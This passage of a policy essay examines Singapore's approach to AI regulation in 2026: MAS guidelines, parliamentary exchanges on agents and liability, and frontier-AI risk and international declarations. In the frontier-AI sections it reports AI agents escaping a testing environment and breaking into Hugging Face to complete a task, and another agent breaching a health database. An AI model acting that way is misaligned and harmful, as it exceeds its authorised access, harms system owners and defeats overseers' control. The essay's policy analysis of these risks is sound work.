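MAS, the financial regulator, has taken a middle course between voluntary guidance and a statute. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering every kind of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations. Institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and control the risks of third-party AI. They can match their effort to the level of risk.

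Responsibility for oversight starts with the board and senior management, who should also set the institution's appetite for AI risk (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). A bank remains accountable for AI in the services it delivers even when another company developed or runs the system (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*).

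MAS can't fine a bank for departing from its guidelines. But according to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, which discusses MAS guidelines in general, MAS may consider compliance when it assesses an institution's risk, and may require the institution to fix what is missing. A bank needs its licence to operate, so it has a strong reason to keep MAS satisfied. The law firm Hogan Lovells described the draft guidelines and a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026 as non-binding, but also as a move towards "supervisory-ready expectations".

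Under IMDA's starter kit, the invented bank whose agent read the files of forty unrelated clients could find the fault and tell nobody. Once the MAS guidelines apply, an inspector could ask which executive was accountable for the agent, how the bank had assessed it before launch, and what the bank had checked about the supplier's model. The bank would struggle to answer without records. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

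MAS published its draft guidelines in November 2025. Tan reports that institutions should meet the first part from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028, almost three years after the draft. The election law took four and a half months from its introduction in Parliament to full effect. The comparison is not quite fair, since banks have to build new controls while the election law only prohibited certain conduct. Still, it weakens the claim that guidance is faster than legislation. Guidance is easier to revise, but Singapore's Parliament can pass laws quickly when the government knows what it wants.

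MDDI told Yeo that sectoral guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policies. It cited the health ministry's updated guidelines on AI in healthcare and those from MAS. Guidelines can therefore be a way to test rules before making them binding, although MDDI has not said what results would decide whether to do so.

### What MPs asked about triggers, oversight and liability

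In May 2026, Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would turn the framework for AI agents from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied, without naming a trigger, that the uses of agents and the right safeguards were still evolving, and that it would watch how each sector deployed agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

There is some reason to keep the decision open. A fixed trigger, such as a certain number of serious incidents, could prompt a law too early or too late, and it would have been useless for election deepfakes, where the government acted on a forecast. But the ministry could still have set a date for a public review or listed the evidence it would consider. The third factor also depends on reports of harm, which companies have no general duty to make. If few reports arrive, existing measures will look effective even if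 they are not.

Lim had also asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability for AI agents that deal with the public when nobody has to disclose that they are agents. MDDI cited the framework's voluntary recommendations, which include having humans review high-stakes or irreversible actions and telling users that they are dealing with an agent.

In July, Yeo also asked whether MDDI would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. The ministry did not say yes or no. The closest it came was to mention the Workplace Fairness Act, but an employer could meet a duty to hire fairly with software that no human checks.

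A language model's output varies by chance, so it can cause serious harm even after a company has taken reasonable precautions. Cai Yinzhou therefore asked whether the ministry was considering strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. MDDI (2026) agreed that some risk may remain despite reasonable safeguards. It pointed to the Online Criminal Harms Act and the laws on misinformation, and said the courts could apply existing tort and contract law.

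Tort law is weakest in the case Cai described. A victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and Cai assumed that it had taken such care. Suppose a clinic tests its chatbot thoroughly, and the chatbot still recommends a dangerous dose to one patient. The patient may have no negligence claim against the clinic or the developer. A contract with generous terms might help, but usually not if the injured person never signed it. Strict liability would move the loss to the company, which can insure against it and has the best chance of reducing the risk. But it could also make small companies reluctant to offer useful products, and the ministry would have to decide whether the developer or the deployer should pay.

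MDDI told Cai that it shared his concerns and would consult practitioners, academics and industry on whether any gaps in accountability needed new legal measures.

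## Does the case hold for the most capable AI models?

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named three risks from AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He said that people could lose control of autonomous systems, that rogue actors could use AI to create biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and that AI could cause pervasive political, social and economic disruption. The first two risks grow with a model's abilities, so they mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

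Singapore's testing kits are for companies that build applications. A bank can use them to check whether its agent opens the wrong files, but not whether the company that trained the underlying model can control that model. In a talk at the Asia Society the day before his UN speech, Balakrishnan called loss of control "a very real risk" and said that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI's kill switch "is fooling you", according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

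Loss of control had already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, as Chee (2026) recounts in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*. The agents attacked the site to complete a task, and OpenAI had not intended them to. In September the Australian prime minister revealed that another OpenAI agent had breached a government health database in June.

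### Applying the government's three factors

MDDI used the law on election deepfakes to illustrate its three factors (deployment, the kind of harm and existing measures). Applying those factors to frontier models is therefore analysis rather than government policy.

The deployment factor fits these risks poorly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, not serving customers, so a regulator who looked only at deployed uses would have had nothing to examine until after the attack. The same is true of a model that is still in training or used only inside the developer's company. Such a model may damage computers in Singapore even if it has no users there.

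The harm a weapon of mass destruction could do is so serious that it ought to count heavily in favour of regulation. It also weakens the argument that regulators need experience first. Teo's comparison with early cars holds only if the first accidents are small enough to learn from, and an engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it and try again.

The government can act on a forecast, as it did before the 2025 election with a rule against fake videos of candidates. Both the harm and the rule were easy to imagine. It is much harder to say how people might lose control of a frontier model, or which legal requirement would prevent it.

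The existing measures that MDDI described in May 2026 mostly protect the targets of an attack. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) can direct the owners of critical systems to act under the Cybersecurity Act, and it wrote to their boards that month to ask for a review of their defences. None of this controls the developer of the model, which leaves a gap under the ministry's third factor.

The social risks fit the three factors better. Fake images and scams reach people in Singapore through platforms, and the government has already passed laws that let it order platforms to remove them. But AI could also disrupt the job market while working as intended, which no safety test would find.

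On balance, the factors favour regulating frontier AI. But the ministry also wants a suitable response, and it is not obvious what Singapore could usefully require an AI lab in California to do.

### How far Singapore's power reaches

Teo (2026) gave the best version of the government's case in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, delivered at an international panel on 20 February 2026. She pointed out that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, yet has to care how aircraft are made and maintained because millions of people pass through its airport. She accepted that understanding AI safety must eventually lead to guardrails, often standards, regulations and laws, but said badly targeted requirements could give citizens "a false promise" of protection.

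That warning is a strong argument against a Singapore law on frontier developers. Barring an unsafe model would protect local customers from its mistakes, much as an airport protects passengers by turning away an unsafe aircraft. But an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory abroad could still attack a Singapore hospital, and voters might believe the law had dealt with that danger.

Singapore also has little leverage over frontier developers. Balakrishnan said that Southeast Asia was unlikely to compete with the United States and China in developing frontier models. Because Singapore's market is small, a developer that disliked its rules could leave without losing much, and local users would probably lose more than the developer.

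Access is uncertain even without such rules. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited set of partners. MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 5 May that the government was not one of them and knew of no local bank that was. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves", the ministry said. It relied instead on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the major laboratories, and was working with partners who had access.

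In its May reply, the ministry said it did not think Mythos changed the situation fundamentally. It described the model as part of a continuum, said that OpenAI's more widely available GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities, and expected open-source models to catch up within months. It had not yet seen fully autonomous agents run an attack from start to finish, but said this was "a matter of time". In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Lee Hui Ying, an MP, asked how the government was assessing the risk from OpenAI models that carried out cyberattacks autonomously. MDDI (2026) referred her to the May reply. That reply's advice, such as patching faster and monitoring networks continuously, was still sound, but its assessment of what agents could do was at least partly out of date.

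In June the US government barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The MP Kenneth Tiong asked how Singapore would protect itself against further restrictions. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access for the foreseeable future, and that Singapore would work with several providers. It added that frontier models meet only a small share of demand, because capable alternatives exist for most uses.

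This reply helps the government's case less than it seems to, because if most users can manage without frontier models, Singapore would lose less by passing a strict testing law that drove away the developers of those models. But MDDI named cybersecurity as one of the uses that frontier access does help, and defenders may need models as good as the attackers'.

Singapore's testers depend on the same goodwill. The Singapore AI Safety Institute can evaluate any model that the public can use or download. It needs the developer's permission to examine a model that is unreleased or used only internally, and no AI law lets it demand access. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports that IMDA formed a frontier safety partnership with Microsoft in June, on the grounds that AI is moving faster than any single organisation can manage. It is unclear whether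 the partnership lets IMDA test models before release, and as a voluntary partner, Microsoft can decide what to share.

Singapore still has some power over frontier models, because its jurisdiction covers the companies and hospitals that use them there and the local offices of the companies that sell them. Parliament could require either group to keep test records or report serious failures. This would not make a laboratory abroad safer, but the government would know more than it does now.

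### What ministers said from September to November 2026

In February, Teo advised Southeast Asian governments to focus on "near and present dangers" such as harmful images and cyberattacks, because policymakers might lose interest in a more theoretical discussion. By September, Singapore's ministers were publicly discussing the loss of control over AI.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. On 17 September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from building aircraft to managing airspace. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote, as Lee reported. She set no date for such a regime. The immediate work she listed for Singapore was testing, technical skills and practical guidance, all of which fit the existing policy.

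Teo herself pointed out a difficulty with the comparison in July. Safety systems for planes, fires and finance assume that the errors they need to catch are human, and AI agents break that assumption, as Chng (2026) reports in *Learning through usage, Singapore seeks AI, quantum computing edge*. Regulators could borrow aviation's use of several layers of protection, but they would have to work out many of the rules afresh.

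On 21 September Finland and Norway published a declaration on frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed it for Singapore, alongside leaders or ministers of 19 other countries and the president of the European Commission. Garekar describes it as a call for binding international oversight, but the text is weaker than that and does not contain the word "binding". The signatories call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, but do not say who would make the tests mandatory or punish a company that skipped them. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states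 when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Even so, Singapore endorsed the word "mandatory", which it avoids in its domestic frameworks. Wong wrote the next day that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). He added that effective safeguards would need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

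Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state at MDDI, was more specific on 24 September. As Lee (2026) reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, he wanted countries to agree on how to evaluate models, when to require extra safeguards and how to share information about incidents. For example, if a model crosses an important capability threshold, its developer might have to control access to dangerous abilities, limit the tools the model can reach and make sure operators can intervene. He did not say where the thresholds should lie, and Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI does not set them either.

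Two days later Balakrishnan told the UN that the world should explore all options, including a framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty, like the UN's convention on climate change, that sets out principles and creates institutions. Countries usually negotiate the detailed obligations later. He also thought the world might need a body with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which mostly agrees technical standards, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. He called for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on autonomous systems, but said it was "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

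On 2 October Teo said that the safeguards of frontier AI companies were important but insufficient. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) lists content filters, user verification and pre-release testing among these safeguards. Her reason was that malicious users can turn to open models, which anyone can download and run without the safeguards. A law requiring companies to test their own products wouldn't solve that problem either, at least once a dangerous model was online. Teo concluded that Singapore had "no better alternative" to stronger cyberdefences. She also said that tests of powerful models would supply the evidence for deciding what limits to set.

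The government's answers at home changed less. MPs asked about AI agents after the Australian breach, and Teo replied on 6 October that no government agency had received a report of an unsupervised agent attacking its systems. The next day Tan Kiat How told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations, including some on incident reporting, applied to agents, and he announced no new legal duty. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026) reports that Tan Kiat How also urged private companies to "take appropriate care and responsibility".

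K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier AI companies for more transparency and cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Asking as a group gives a small country more influence than asking alone, but the companies can still refuse.

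On 14 October, the day it released its testing guide for agents, IMDA announced the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce. AsiaOne reported that the taskforce has more than 20 leaders and experts from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI. It will help the infocomm and media sector defend itself against AI-enabled attacks and will publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. Its job does not include supervising the companies that develop frontier AI.

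Wong made Singapore's most practical international proposal on 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. He suggested a pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of AI incident and on what information to share, then exchange reports securely. The reports would include near misses, which reveal a danger without causing harm. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports his remark that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also encounter serious failures. Countries would consider a wider framework only after they had learned from the pilot what works, which is much the same method that IMDA follows at home.

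On 9 November, nine countries signed a further declaration in Paris that went beyond the September text in some respects. Singapore was not among them. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) records a commitment by developers to keep mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use", the stages at which Singapore's deployment factor is weakest. The signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Singapore's reasons for not signing are unclear, and its absence need not mean that it objected.

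At home the government still emphasised tools and standards. On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state at MDDI, told Parliament that the government would work with industry and assess whether Singapore might eventually need a national registry of AI agents. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) adds that Singapore plans to promote common testing tools for agents when it chairs ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, in 2027. Singapore's bargaining position had not improved. According to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026), the United States introduced new restrictions on selling advanced chips to Singapore later in November, and Teo promised that legitimate businesses would keep their access to AI infrastructure.

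### Does the call for rules abroad undercut the policy at home?

The two policies are arguably consistent. Singapore's voluntary frameworks deal mostly with applications, whose failures a local company can often find and correct. The international rules it wants would apply to models that foreign companies build and that Singapore may not be able to inspect. If its own law can't reach the danger from those models, Singapore has good reason to seek a treaty. Tan Kiat How said that the point was "not to make every country regulate AI in the same way". AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan argued that shared rules constrain powerful states and leave weaker ones with more autonomy.

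But if a UN convention one day required frontier models to be tested before release, Singapore would probably need a statute to apply that requirement to companies in its jurisdiction. Treaties bind governments, which generally need domestic law to bind companies. Airlines, for example, have to follow international safety standards because national regulators enforce them. No such AI convention exists yet, so Singapore can for now favour binding international rules while keeping testing voluntary at home.

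Some of the ministers' reasons for international rules also apply at home. Tan Kiat How wanted enough common ground "so that competition does not become recklessness". Two Singapore companies racing to sell hiring software face similar pressure, though with far lower stakes. Balakrishnan told the UN that rules "do not stop us or slow us down", whereas Wong had argued in 2023 that strict licensing would stifle innovation. The two statements are compatible if Balakrishnan meant well-designed rules and Wong meant excessive ones, but then the objection applies only to bad laws.

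OpenAI's failure to contain its agents weakens the case for relying on frontier developers to test their own models, and Singapore's ministers now seem to accept this. But the failure has little bearing on whether a Singapore clinic should have to test its appointment chatbot.

The international route also has a serious weakness, because neither the United States nor China signed the September declaration. President Trump repeated at the UN on 22 September that warnings about AI safety were a hoax. Singapore could spend years seeking a convention that never binds the developers it is most worried about. That risk strengthens the case for doing what domestic law can in the meantime.

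Incident reporting is the clearest example. Singapore can share with other countries only the incidents it hears about, and Wong said near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements. Parliament could require companies that use or sell frontier models in Singapore to report serious failures and near misses. Jurisdiction would not be an obstacle, and the duty wouldn't depend on an agreed safety test. Officials could fairly answer that they need to settle the categories of incident first, since a vague duty might produce thousands of useless reports or discourage companies from looking for faults. That would justify running the pilot before passing a law, but Wong gave no end date for the pilot.
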